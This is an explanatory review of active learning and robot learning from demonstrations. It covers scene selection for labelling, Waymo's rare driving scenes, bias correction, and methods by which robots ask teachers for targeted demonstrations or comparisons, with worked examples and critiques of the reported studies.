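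On 18 simulated kitchen tasks with 20 starting positions each, CAPEX succeeded in 193 of 360 attempts, compared with 45 when Astra planned one position at a time. The cost per successful demonstration fell from $9.15 to $1.83, and the time from about 40 minutes to 7. With Qwen3.8-27B, a model that runs locally, CAPEX succeeded in only 5 of 350 attempts, so the approach depends heavily on the demonstrator. On a physical two-armed robot, CAPEX succeeded in 40 of 42 attempts at two tasks.

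Astra's demonstrations were often nearly as useful as human ones. After long training on five tasks, two kinds of policy that started from scratch succeeded 45% and 50% of the time with Astra's demonstrations, and 47% and 50% with the same number of human ones. A policy pretrained on human data succeeded 56% of the time with Astra's demonstrations and 71% with human ones, and most of that gap came from one task, moving an object from a toaster to the counter. However, Aarya and colleagues chose these tasks from the six at which CAPEX had succeeded in at least 15 of 20 attempts, so the comparison leaves out tasks at which it succeeded less often. In a small physical test with 20 demonstrations per task, policies succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts with Astra's demonstrations and 9 of 60 with human ones, which is too few attempts to tell which demonstrations were better.

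CAPEX keeps only successes, so its data favour existing skills, as MimicGen's do, and Aarya and colleagues say that experience cannot make up for a skill the model lacks. Once its memory of earlier attempts contained at least one success, using that memory raised the success rate from 54% to 65% on the same starting positions. When the memory held only failures, the robot succeeded 7 times in 67 attempts, compared with 14 when Aarya and colleagues cleared the memory first. That drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the robot learned anything from failures alone. It would be natural to ask a person for the missing first success, but CAPEX has no step for doing so.

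## Experiments on which recorded scenes people should label

A robot that asks for help while it works can ask only about the present moment. Many robotics teams also keep large logs of past work, and a program can compare millions of recorded scenes before anyone labels one. In pool-based active learning, the program picks a batch of unlabelled scenes, people label them, the model trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Most experiments on how to choose what to label have used photographs instead of robot logs. Public photo collections already include labels, so a program can supply them in place of a person.

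### Three rules that pick three different scenes

Uncertainty sampling picks the scene about which the current model is least sure, such as the one with the smallest margin between its two most likely answers. Diversity sampling picks scenes unlike those that already have labels. One version, Coreset, takes the scene farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. Coverage-based selection looks for a scene that resembles many others, so that one answer serves them all. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, measure the coverage of a labelled set L as

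C(L) = average over all scenes x of max k(x, x′),

where the maximum runs over the labelled scenes x′, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical scenes and falls towards 0 with distance. Their method, MaxHerding, repeatedly adds the scene that raises C the most.

Suppose a delivery robot must learn which obstacles it can drive over, and its log describes each scene only by the obstacle's height. People have labelled a 2 cm obstacle "drive over" and a 10 cm obstacle "go round". The pool holds 42 unlabelled scenes, and the similarity of two scenes is exp(−d²/8), where d is the difference in height in centimetres.

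| Height | Scenes in the pool | Model's probability of "go round" | Distance to nearest labelled height | Gain in total similarity from one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 1 | 50% | 4 cm | 0.9 |
| 14 cm | 40 | 95% | 4 cm | 34.6 |
| 30 cm | 1 | 99% | 20 cm | 1.0 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the 6 cm obstacle, whose label would show more exactly where the answer changes. Diversity sampling picks the one at 30 cm, which could be a rare object or a smudge on the lens. MaxHerding picks a 14 cm obstacle. The model is 95% sure about it, but two labels are little basis for such confidence. If the 40 obstacles turn out to be heaps of leaves, one answer corrects the model's predictions for all of them.

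Real systems measure the distance between lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the images, and a detail such as the drawer latch described earlier may barely affect those numbers.

### Typical scenes first, uncertain ones later

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, use a simple model to explain why the best rule depends on the budget. In their example, 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and the hard kind needs ten times as many labels. With m₁ easy labels and m₂ hard ones, the error is

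0.8 · exp(−m₁) + 0.2 · exp(−0.1 · m₂).

The first easy label cuts the error by 51 percentage points, while the first hard one would cut it by only 2. After four easy labels, a fifth would cut it by 0.9 points, so a hard label would then help more. If the hard kind made up 1 case in 2,000, the switch would come after ten easy labels, and all the hard labels together could lower the error by at most 0.05 points. A rule designed to improve average accuracy therefore gains little by selecting cases that rare. Real networks may not follow this formula, but Hacohen and colleagues found a similar switch in their experiments.

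The paper's method for small budgets, TypiClust, first trains a network to describe the images without labels. It then groups similar images and picks the most typical image from each of the largest groups that have no label yet. The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With labels for ten images chosen by TypiClust, a learner that also used the unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, which the paper reports as a 39.4% improvement over random choice. Uncertainty sampling and the other established methods did no better than random choice at such budgets.

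Choosing the images a model is most uncertain about works poorly when few images are labelled, and better estimates of uncertainty do not fix this. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether the problem was that a model with few labels cannot judge its own uncertainty. They trained a second network on all the CIFAR-10 labels and used its much better uncertainty estimates to choose images for the model with few labels. At low budgets, these images were even worse training data than those chosen by the ordinary uncertainty methods.

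A team rarely knows in advance whether its budget counts as small. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) combines the two approaches by multiplying each scene's similarity by the model's uncertainty about that scene before averaging. If uncertainty is 1 minus the margin, the 14 cm obstacles in the example have a weight of 0.10, and labelling one gains 3.5, compared with 0.9 for the 6 cm obstacle. Once the model is 99% sure about the 14 cm obstacles, their weight drops to 0.02 and the gain to 0.7, so the method picks the 6 cm obstacle instead.

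Two automatic adjustments strengthen this shift:

- The method rescales the model's probabilities until its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out labels. A poor model then becomes about equally unsure of everything, which leaves only coverage to decide.
- It sets the range of the similarity to the smallest distance between any two labelled scenes. As labels accumulate, this range shrinks until each scene represents only itself, which leaves only uncertainty to decide.

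The table shows how much accuracy each method gained or lost on CIFAR-10 compared with random choice, in percentage points.

| Method | Low budget | Middle budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin (uncertainty) | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Coreset (diversity) | −2.7 | −13 | −10 |
| TypiClust (typical examples) | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 |
| MaxHerding (coverage) | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 |

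Uncertainty Herding also had the best average at every budget level on the other four image collections. The researchers sorted the budgets into three levels by hand, so a team can't use the results to work out which level applies to its own log. This matters less for a method that does well at all three levels.

### When dense regions crowd out small classes

These averages are weak evidence about rare categories, because the standard collections have roughly equal numbers of images per category. Bae and colleagues also made deliberately unbalanced versions for *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*. In these, choosing images from the densest regions can leave small categories with no labels. ProbCover, an earlier coverage method that treats an image as covered if it lies within a fixed distance of a labelled one, lost accuracy on two of the unbalanced sets as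 it received more labels. Coreset, which had done worse than random choice on the balanced sets, generally did better than random on the unbalanced ones. MaxHerding's lead over TypiClust also grew.

Hacohen and colleagues found that TypiClust worked best on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 when few examples could be labelled, but their comparison predates MaxHerding. Typical examples can evidently still help when classes are unequal in size, though they are not the best choice available.

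MaxHerding works better because, for each scene, it counts only the closest labelled one, so a second label in the same place adds almost nothing. In an illustration with 80% of the points in one cluster and 20% in another, MaxHerding picks its first point from the large cluster and its second from the small one, while ProbCover picks both from the large one.

This still does little to get very rare scenes labelled. Suppose five scenes in a log of 10,000 show a rare event. Labelling one of them can raise the total similarity by at most 5. If another label in a group of 1,000 ordinary scenes raises the similarity of each by 0.01, the total rises by 10, so the method picks the ordinary scene.

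### Asking for an example of a rare category

The program could instead name the category it needs and let the teacher find examples. *Can I see an Example?* (Hayes, Nickel and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs labelled with objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Given a person and a sandwich, for example, the model might have to supply the relation "eating". The model first trained on common categories, then received 600 new examples in each of ten rounds. The paper's method, QBCat-Tail, picked rare categories at random and requested examples of them. The competing methods chose particular items for labelling, either at random or by how uncertain the model was about them.

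On rare categories, QBCat-Tail beat the next-best method by 3.4% in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. On the natural mix of categories, its lead was 1.2%. The uncertainty methods did about as well as random selection because they kept selecting common categories.

"Rare" here means having fewer examples than the average category, a mild standard that 187 of the 253 attributes and 37 of the 46 relations meet. The teacher was a program that took its examples from data with existing labels, so finding them took no human effort, whereas a person would have to view about 2,000 scenes for each example of a 1-in-2,000 event. Hayes and colleagues suggest giving the teacher a search engine or pages of thumbnails, but leave this to future work. The method also needs a list of categories, so it cannot request a kind of latch that nobody has listed.

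### Selecting scenes from driving logs

Driving suits these experiments because test cars record far more than people can label. *ActiveAD* (2024) selects scenes for training an end-to-end driving model, which turns sensor data directly into a planned path. With 30% of the data, the model planned about as well as the best existing model, but it was far worse at recognising other road users and predicting their movements than when trained on all the data.

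*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also matched training on the full dataset with a 30% budget, using a planning model called VAD-Tiny. It acknowledges that open-loop metrics may not reflect real-world performance. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from recorded images but never drives it, so its mistakes don't affect the images it gets next. The paper breaks down its results by weather, lighting and driving command, but these categories are so broad that a good score at night is weak evidence of how the model would handle a rare event such as a falling bicycle.

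Other work searches for rare objects. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) trains a model to estimate how common each object's features are within its class, then sends the objects with the least common features for labelling. This could find an odd-looking lorry that a search for lorries would return among thousands of ordinary ones. *VLMine* (2024) has a vision-language model describe each image in keywords and selects images with uncommon keywords. Testing such methods is hard because driving datasets seldom label rarity within a class. *VLMine* notes that researchers have used size as a substitute, counting large vehicles and short pedestrians as rare, and calls this far from ideal.

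### Waymo's collection of rare driving scenes

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has built the kind of search tool that Hayes and colleagues left for later. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 segments from Waymo's logs. Each lasts 20 seconds, which makes about 22 hours, although the paper gives 12 hours. The team sorted the logs into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris. Software had already marked objects, their movements and the road layout, so the team could write rules to find events such as a cyclist losing control or an emergency vehicle blocking the road. They also used a large language model to search for particular unusual objects.

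In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then rejected about 70% of what it found, leaving roughly 0.03%, or one mile in 3,100. That share covers all categories of event combined, so any single category is much rarer. It also excludes events the search missed, which only a large random audit of the discarded miles could reveal.

The raters had to judge what the car should do, which took several steps:

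1. A rater finds the earliest moment at which the critical event is visible in the camera images.
2. A motion model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them down to a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three, including at least one good path, and scores each from 0 to 10.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. The rater may deduct more if several faults coincide.

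A model's planned path then gets the score of a rated path that it closely follows. At 40 km/h or more, "closely" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. Beyond that, the score falls quickly, so a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets 6.3. The final score cannot fall below 4, so a harmless path that no rater considered can get the same score as one that ends in a crash.

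Xu and colleagues compared these scores with the usual measure, the average distance from the path the car took. Across 19 submitted models, the two measures agreed only loosely. One model had one of the smallest distances but scored lower than most others, while another had a large distance but scored near the top. When a scooter falls into the road, braking and swerving may both be sensible, but the log records only what the car did.

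Training on the rare scenes brought little measurable gain. Fine-tuning a baseline model on the dataset raised its score in an internal test from 7.14 to 7.22, and using more cameras added another 0.08. The 2,037 training segments contain only the recorded path, because the raters scored only the validation and test segments.

### Correcting for the choice of scenes

When a team deliberately chooses unusual scenes to label, the labels no longer represent the whole log. Suppose a log has a million scenes, 1% of them rare, and the policy errs in 50% of the rare scenes and 2% of the others. The policy's true error rate is 2.48%. The team labels 100 scenes using a rule that picks a rare one half the time. It should find about 25 errors in 50 rare scenes and 1 in 50 ordinary ones, an error rate of about 26% in the labelled sample.

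Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving the m-th labelled scene the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1 / ((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1),

where N is the number of scenes in the pool, M the number of labels and qₘ the probability with which the rule picked that scene at that point. In the example, each rare scene has a weight of about 0.02 and each ordinary one about 1.98. The weighted error rate is (25 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 100, or 2.48%, as it should be.

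The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still very noisy. A single error in an ordinary scene accounts for four fifths of it. The estimate would have been 0.5% without that error and about 4.5% with a second one. In this example, 100 random scenes would give a somewhat steadier estimate of the overall rate, but they would include only about one rare scene.

The weights also work only if every scene has some chance of being selected. If the rule never picks slips with transparent cups, weighting can't make up for their absence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking scenes at random a small share of the time, much as ASKDAGGER asks some questions at random.

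The weights helped less in training. They improved linear regression, a simple model in which every example affects the whole fit, but made no difference to neural networks or slightly harmed them. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a network usually fits its training data better than new data, which makes it look better than it is. Selecting hard cases makes it look worse, so the two biases partly cancel, and removing only one can increase the total error.

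Weighting the training data this way would also undo the purpose of selecting rare scenes to teach rare behaviours, because at 0.02 each, the 50 rare scenes would together count as much as one unweighted scene. But leaving out any correction can also lower performance. In the Visual Genome experiment, models trained on many rare examples scored 0.780 for naming relations on the natural mix of categories, compared with 0.958 after a final adjustment to that mix. Hayes and colleagues made the adjustment on a temporary copy of the model, so the original kept what it had learned from the rare examples.

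### From labelling images to teaching actions

The statistical lessons are the ones that apply most directly to robots. A team with few labels should not rely on uncertainty alone, and a team that selects its data needs a separate random sample to measure overall performance. Diversity among the selected images may matter even more than it does with photographs, because a driving log recorded at ten images per second contains 200 nearly identical views of one 20-second event. A program that takes the 200 most uncertain images could fill a batch with images of a single falling scooter.

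Uncertainty is harder to interpret when a model predicts actions than when it classifies images. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has one right category, but a driving model's prediction may be uncertain only because the car could safely pass an obstacle on either side. INSIGHT estimates this kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, separately. Plain uncertainty sampling would keep selecting such scenes for people to label.

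The effect of labelling actions is also less certain, because a policy trained on well-chosen scenes can still drift off course, as in behaviour cloning. Waymo's raters faced a related problem when they compared each proposed path with the recorded movements of other road users. The recording couldn't show how a driver behind might have reacted to a sudden swerve.

A person can judge a recorded scene without being able to supply the missing action. A rater can see that a robot should have gripped a slipping cup sooner, but the images do not show how much force would have held the cup without breaking it. To learn that, the robot needs someone to perform the recovery.

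## Experiments on what a robot should ask its teacher to show

If a robot can ask its teacher to make a cup slip, it does not have to wait for that to happen by chance. But it must first work out what is missing from its data, then describe it in a way the teacher can act on.

Requests range from vague to exact. A robot can mark a stretch of its movement as poor, name a starting position, name a feature of the task that needs more attention, or show two complete movements and ask which is better. An exact request leaves the teacher less to work out, but its quality is limited by the robot's own description of the task.

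### Slowing down where good examples are missing

Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee (2026), in *LOPAL*, had a robot arm slow down and light a red lamp wherever it lacked good examples, so that the user could push it onto a better path. Their method assumes that every demonstration has good and bad stretches, and that something can score each moment from 0 to 1. It works as follows:

1. A statistical model learns which arm positions go with which scores at each stage of the movement.
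2. The robot plans a movement that follows the best-scoring examples at each stage, so it can join the good start of one demonstration to the good finish of another.
3. Where even the best score is below 0.7, the robot takes a straight line between the good stretches on either side.
4. As it approaches a poor stretch, it multiplies its speed by 0.4 + 0.6·l, where l is the lowest score it expects just ahead.
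5. If the user pushes the arm, the arm yields, and the system records the corrected movement as a new demonstration.

The arm therefore moves at full speed when l is 1, at 70% when l is 0.5, and at 40% when l is 0.

Eight people used LOPAL to teach a physical arm to trace a copper pipe with a probe without losing contact. LOPAL's planner outperformed one that ignored the scores by up to 27.31% on average, depending on the number of demonstrations. Because both planners learned from the same demonstrations, this figure measures the benefit of using the scores, not of asking for corrections. The study reports how the slowing and the lamp affected the user's effort, but not how they affected the quality of what the robot learned.

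Someone also has to supply the score, which here came from the contact between probe and pipe. The robot can mark only stretches where the expected score is already low. If a new clamp appeared on a well-demonstrated part of the pipe, the expected score there would still be high, and the robot would approach the clamp at full speed.

### Asking for a demonstration from a particular start

People who choose their own demonstrations tend to cover a task unevenly. Hou's *Active Robot Learning from Demonstrations for Sub-Optimal Human Teaching* describes a 2023 method in which the robot steers its teacher towards a chosen mix of demonstrations. The method treats data collection as a planning problem with a fixed number of steps and allows for uncertainty about what data each request will produce. In simulated data collection, it reached various target mixes. Physical robots that learned from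 the more balanced data also did better in situations they had not seen.

A balanced dataset is not always the best target. Hou points out that a car may need more demonstrations of meeting an oncoming vehicle than of driving along an empty road, even though it meets oncoming vehicles less often. The best mix also changes as the policy improves, so nobody can set it in advance.

EARLY, the method that Hou and Eiben (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, propose, chooses its requests during training instead. The robot learns by trial and error and adds the teacher's demonstrations to its own attempts. It measures its uncertainty about a whole attempt as

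u = average over all steps of | r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |,

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the robot predicts for taking action a in state s, r is the reward it then receives, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. For example, a robot might expect 900 points, lose 1 point for taking a step, and then expect only 700. That step contributes |−1 + 700 − 900| = 201 to the average. The procedure is:

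1. The robot makes an attempt from a random starting position and stores that position with the attempt's uncertainty.
2. It compares this uncertainty with those of its 20 most recent attempts, and decides to ask if the latest ranks in the top 35% to 55%, depending on the task.
3. It asks for a complete demonstration from whichever recent starting position had the highest uncertainty.
4. The demonstration joins the training data, and the loop continues until the robot has used up its 60 requests.

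A third or more of attempts lead to a request, so EARLY is hardly selective about when to ask, though it does select the starting position.

Hou and Eiben tested EARLY on three simulated navigation tasks, with a path-planning program as the teacher. EARLY reached the teacher's level in all three. In the easiest, it needed about 40,000 steps of practice, compared with 80,000 for a method that asks about isolated states and 97,000 for one that collects demonstrations from random starts before training. Neither of the other methods reached the teacher's level in the two harder tasks.

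Eighteen people then used a joystick to teach the easiest task with each of these three methods. EARLY again learned fastest, in about 54,000 steps on average, compared with 69,000 and 93,000 for the other two methods. When people chose the starting positions themselves, nine of the 18 tried to spread them evenly, and only four looked for positions that seemed critical.

These results do not show how much of the gain came from choosing good starting positions. The method with demonstrations collected in advance also used a different learning algorithm, and the method that asked about isolated states received short fragments instead of whole demonstrations. The experiments did not test EARLY's own learner with demonstrations from random starting positions, which would have measured the effect more directly.

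EARLY can request demonstrations only from starting positions in its recent attempts, so a rare situation must still occur once before EARLY can request a demonstration of it. A very uncertain start can then remain at the top of the list for 20 attempts. At one request per three attempts, a single occurrence could lead to about seven demonstrations.

A starting position can describe a cup that is already tilting, but not a dog that walks in halfway through the task. Hou and Eiben acknowledge that starting position was the only feature they used, and that they assumed the teacher would match each request exactly. They suggest that a more general method should also consider how likely the teacher is to be able to provide what the robot requests. Hou adds that the methods assume someone can reset the scene to any state, which is impractical outside simulation. A home robot's owner would have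 to put the cup, the table and the arm back into position each time.

### Naming the feature that the teacher neglected

A teacher showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to a nearby laptop. The robot sees the cup pass the laptop at many distances and cannot tell whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a way to find such neglected features and ask about them.

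Their robot learns a reward function, which scores whole movements, and then prefers the movements that score highest. The score is a weighted sum of features such as the distance from the laptop. Merker and colleagues assume that a teacher demonstrates movement τ with a probability proportional to

exp( Σᵢ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ) ),

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i, θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention the teacher paid to it. Only the product of β and θ affects the demonstrations. If β is zero, they look the same whatever the value of θ, and more demonstrations of the same sort will not help. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying or ASQ, proceeds as follows:

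1. A language model goes through a list of candidate features and keeps those that seem to matter for the task.
2. The system calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variance with what simulated teachers produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it. This step is necessary because distances and angles have different natural ranges.
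4. For every possible set of neglected features, it multiplies the prior probability of the set by the probability of each observed variance, and picks the set with the highest result.
5. The robot names the features in that set, for instance by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on them.
6. The system learns the weights from all the demonstrations. It relies mainly on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

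Four features give 16 possible sets to compare in step 4. If all 16 are equally likely at the start, the calculation reduces to a separate test for each feature, and the robot names every feature whose variance is more typical of features the teacher neglected than of those the teacher attended to.

In the simulated tests, an arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. It had to stay away from both, keep the cup upright and remain close to the table. A simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these four features, then up to five more in response to requests. Merker and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds. ASQ beat requests about randomly chosen features in all four cases with one neglected feature, and came close to a version that was given the right answer. When the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions, the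 language model filtered them out and ASQ kept its advantage.

In one case, the teacher ignored height above the table, but the robot's movements still scored well from the start because those that met the other three goals often stayed low anyway. A request about height would have helped little. The test was easier than one with people because the simulated teacher followed the same formula that the learner assumed.

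### Twelve people and a mug of coffee

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a physical Franka arm by guiding it with their hands. Each person worked under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the second, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the neglected feature. Everyone heard all four goals beforehand and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was the person in one task and the laptop in the other. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested how the robot asked for help, not whether it could identify what it had neglected.

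The researchers measured success by the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest, as a fraction of the range across all test movements. The new demonstrations changed this score as follows:

| Request | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its own attempt | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The difference of 0.021 is statistically significant but small, about 2% of the range. It also depends on the last step of the method. When the learner gave all demonstrations equal weight, naming the feature changed the score by −0.017, no better than the other requests. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant.

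Merker and colleagues reply that the special weighting makes sense only if the robot has told people what to focus on. Otherwise, the weighting would depend on an assumption about their attention that nobody can verify. This reasonably defends the method as a whole, but the study provides little evidence that the robot's words alone produce better demonstrations.

Naming a feature changed what people did. Most reported emphasising that feature, whereas those who watched the robot's attempt often misjudged what it had got wrong. People who heard a feature named also became less consistent about the other features.

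But the demonstrators disagreed about what the request meant. Some took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and passed fairly close to it. Others kept as far away as they could. Compared with unguided demonstrations, the distance to the laptop varied more than twice as much between demonstrators, and the distance to the person more than four times as much. If a team pooled these demonstrations and ran ASQ's test again, this variation could look like neglect. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour to the request.

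### Choosing a comparison by how much it would reveal

A person who struggled to show the right distance may find recognising it easier. The follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), uses the same diagnosis to choose comparison questions.

The usual rule for choosing a comparison is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. If the robot has M equally plausible candidates for the reward function, the gain in bits is

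(1/M) · Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) · log₂ [ M · P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′) ],

where q runs over the two possible answers and w over the candidates. P(q | w) is the probability of answer q if w is the true reward function. In its simplest form, the probability that a person prefers movement A to movement B is

P(A | w) = exp(R_w(A)) / [ exp(R_w(A)) + exp(R_w(B)) ],

where R_w is the reward according to w. People thus usually choose the better movement, but make more mistakes when the two are close.

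For example, a robot might have two candidates. Both subtract 1.1 points for each second a movement takes. The first also adds 0.2 points for each centimetre of distance from the laptop, while the second ignores the laptop. The robot can choose from three comparisons.

| How movement A differs from movement B | Chance of choosing A if the laptop matters | Chance of choosing A if it doesn't | Information gain |
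|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds faster | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| 11 cm further from the laptop | 90% | 50% | 0.15 bits |
| 22 cm further from the laptop but 2 seconds slower | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

In the third comparison, the first candidate gives A an advantage of 22 × 0.2 − 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 points, and the second gives it a disadvantage of 2.2. Because exp(2.2) is about 9, the odds are about 9 to 1 for A under the first candidate and 9 to 1 against it under the second. Each possible answer contributes 0.9 · log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.2, or 0.53, to the sum. Adding the two contributions and dividing by M = 2 gives 0.53 bits. If the person chooses A, the probability that the laptop matters rises from 50% to 90%.

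The robot would learn nothing useful from the first comparison, because both candidates predict the same answer. It would also learn nothing about the laptop from comparing two movements that are equally good under both candidates, even though the person's choice would be impossible to predict. Choosing questions by information gain therefore avoids one weakness of plain uncertainty sampling, which can keep selecting cases that are truly ambiguous.

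Careless demonstrations can lead a robot using this rule to choose poor questions. Suppose they leave the robot with only a 5% probability that the laptop matters. The third comparison then has an expected gain of only 0.12 bits, so the robot may well ask about something else. Even if it asks and the person chooses A, the probability that the laptop matters rises only to 32%.

*Asking Smarter Questions* avoids this by correcting the robot's beliefs before the first question. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the ordinary rule selects comparisons about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

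In simulation, correcting the beliefs improved the score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information gain, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, who compared simulated movements on a screen, correcting the beliefs and naming the feature each helped by a similar amount, and doing both helped most. The participants gave no demonstrations. A simulated teacher had supplied the careless ones, and the researchers told the system which features that teacher had neglected.

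In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, naming that feature made the score rise over the first few questions and then fall. Every answer concerned that feature, so its weight kept growing, and the others shrank because the method limits the total size of the weights. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the teacher's focus as the robot learns, but have not tested this. The study with people ended after ten questions, so it cannot show whether the same decline would follow.

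They also used the learned rewards to pick movements for a physical arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. With corrected beliefs, the arm kept clear of both and pointed the blade away from the cat. With the standard method, it passed closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. When the demonstrations had neglected the blade's direction, even randomly chosen comparisons worked about as well, because that direction varied widely among the available movements.

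Choosing between two movements gives at most one bit of information, so telling 1,000 equally likely candidates apart takes at least ten answers, and more if people make mistakes. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that comparisons can require many more rounds of interaction than demonstrations do. He credits selecting questions by information gain with a tenfold saving in data over earlier selection rules. Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking. To get more from each question, he describes letting people say that two movements are about the same, how strongly they prefer one, or whether they want more or less of a feature such as speed.

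Comparisons have a further disadvantage for rare behaviours because the robot must supply both movements. It cannot ask which of two recoveries is better unless it can already produce, simulate or retrieve at least one. If the robot drops the cup in both movements, it learns nothing from the answer about how to catch it.

### Choosing the type of question

A demonstration can show the robot a recovery it could not have invented, and a comparison can then refine that recovery. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier system that automatically chooses whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a yes-or-no verdict on a single movement.

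It can measure them all in the same way because each answer is a choice from a set. In a comparison, the person prefers one movement to another. In a demonstration, the person in effect prefers one movement to every other that could start from the same state. The system finds the best question of each type by information gain, and then picks the type with the highest value of

information gain / log(cost).

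Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict. These numbers are illustrative, and a later section covers how demanding each type is for real teachers.

Dividing by the logarithm of the teacher's time understates how much longer some questions take. A demonstration takes four times as long as a verdict here, but the system selects it if it yields more than about 1.9 times as much information. This threshold also depends on the unit of time. If the same times were expressed as 200 and 50, a ratio of about 1.4 would be enough. A team that wants the most information per minute of the teacher's time should divide by the time itself.

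In simulation, the best type of question changed as the robot learned. When the robot ignored the teacher's effort and could ask for demonstrations, it usually asked for one and then switched to comparisons. In a task without demonstrations, it asked for corrections in 14 to 18 of 20 questions before switching. When it took effort into account, it asked for more verdicts. Across the tasks, INQUIRE learned better on average than systems limited to one type of question or a fixed sequence of types. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same state, because a second demonstration from there would look almost like the first.

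The simulated teacher never made mistakes. Mistakes matter more for some types of query than for others, because a clumsy demonstration still contains useful information, while a robot given a mistaken verdict learns the opposite of the truth. Fitzgerald and colleagues propose a separate error setting for each type. Their robot also has to ask from its current state. It could decide that a demonstration of a recovery would be more informative than a comparison, but it could not ask the teacher to make the cup slip first.

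### Gaps that the robot's features cannot express

All these methods need someone to describe the task, whether through a score, a starting position or a list of features. The robot cannot ask about anything the description leaves out. Merker and colleagues take the list of candidate features as given, and their experiments always included every feature that mattered, although leaving one out would have been a stricter test.

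A missing feature can also make the robot ask the wrong question. Suppose a teacher holds full cups upright but lets empty ones tilt, and the robot has no feature for how full a cup is. Tilt varies widely across the demonstrations, so the robot reports that it is uncertain about tilt. The teacher demonstrates again with some cups full and some empty, so the tilt still varies, and the robot can't identify fullness as the reason.

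The knife experiment came close to testing this. The feature for the stove was the gripper's distance from the centre of the cooktop, which Merker and colleagues acknowledge is only a loose measure of how close the gripper is to the stove. With a cooktop 60 cm wide, a gripper 35 cm from the centre may be only 5 cm from the edge. No weight on that distance can fully correct the error, because the edge is closer to the centre in some directions than in others.

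ASQ can overlook a listed feature if the situation where it matters is rare, because it treats steady values as a sign of the teacher's attention. If the only person in the room stood in the same far corner during all the demonstrations, their distance from the arm would vary little. The robot could conclude that the teacher had paid attention to that distance, although nobody had shown what to do when a person leans across the table. Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant or are rarely relevant as a source of gaps, but their test looks for high variance and would probably miss these.

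The language model that filters the list may also remove rare hazards. Its instructions tell it to keep a feature only if ignoring it would "commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and to drop it when in doubt. A latch that matters in one drawer out of 2,000 fails that test, however much damage pulling the drawer would do. In the method that chooses comparisons, the robot then starts out believing that the feature's weight is close to zero. The filter saves the teacher from pointless questions about forks and apples, but a team interested in rare behaviour should probably ask the model about severity as well as frequency.

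Merker and colleagues accept that errors in the diagnosis carry over into the questions, and suggest revising the diagnosis as answers arrive. They propose adding a first step to the original method, in which the robot names the features it is uncertain about and asks whether they matter. Both changes would help with features already on the list. They also cite earlier work in which a robot flags human input that none of its candidate reward functions can explain. This could reveal a missing feature, but only after a person's behaviour has depended on it.

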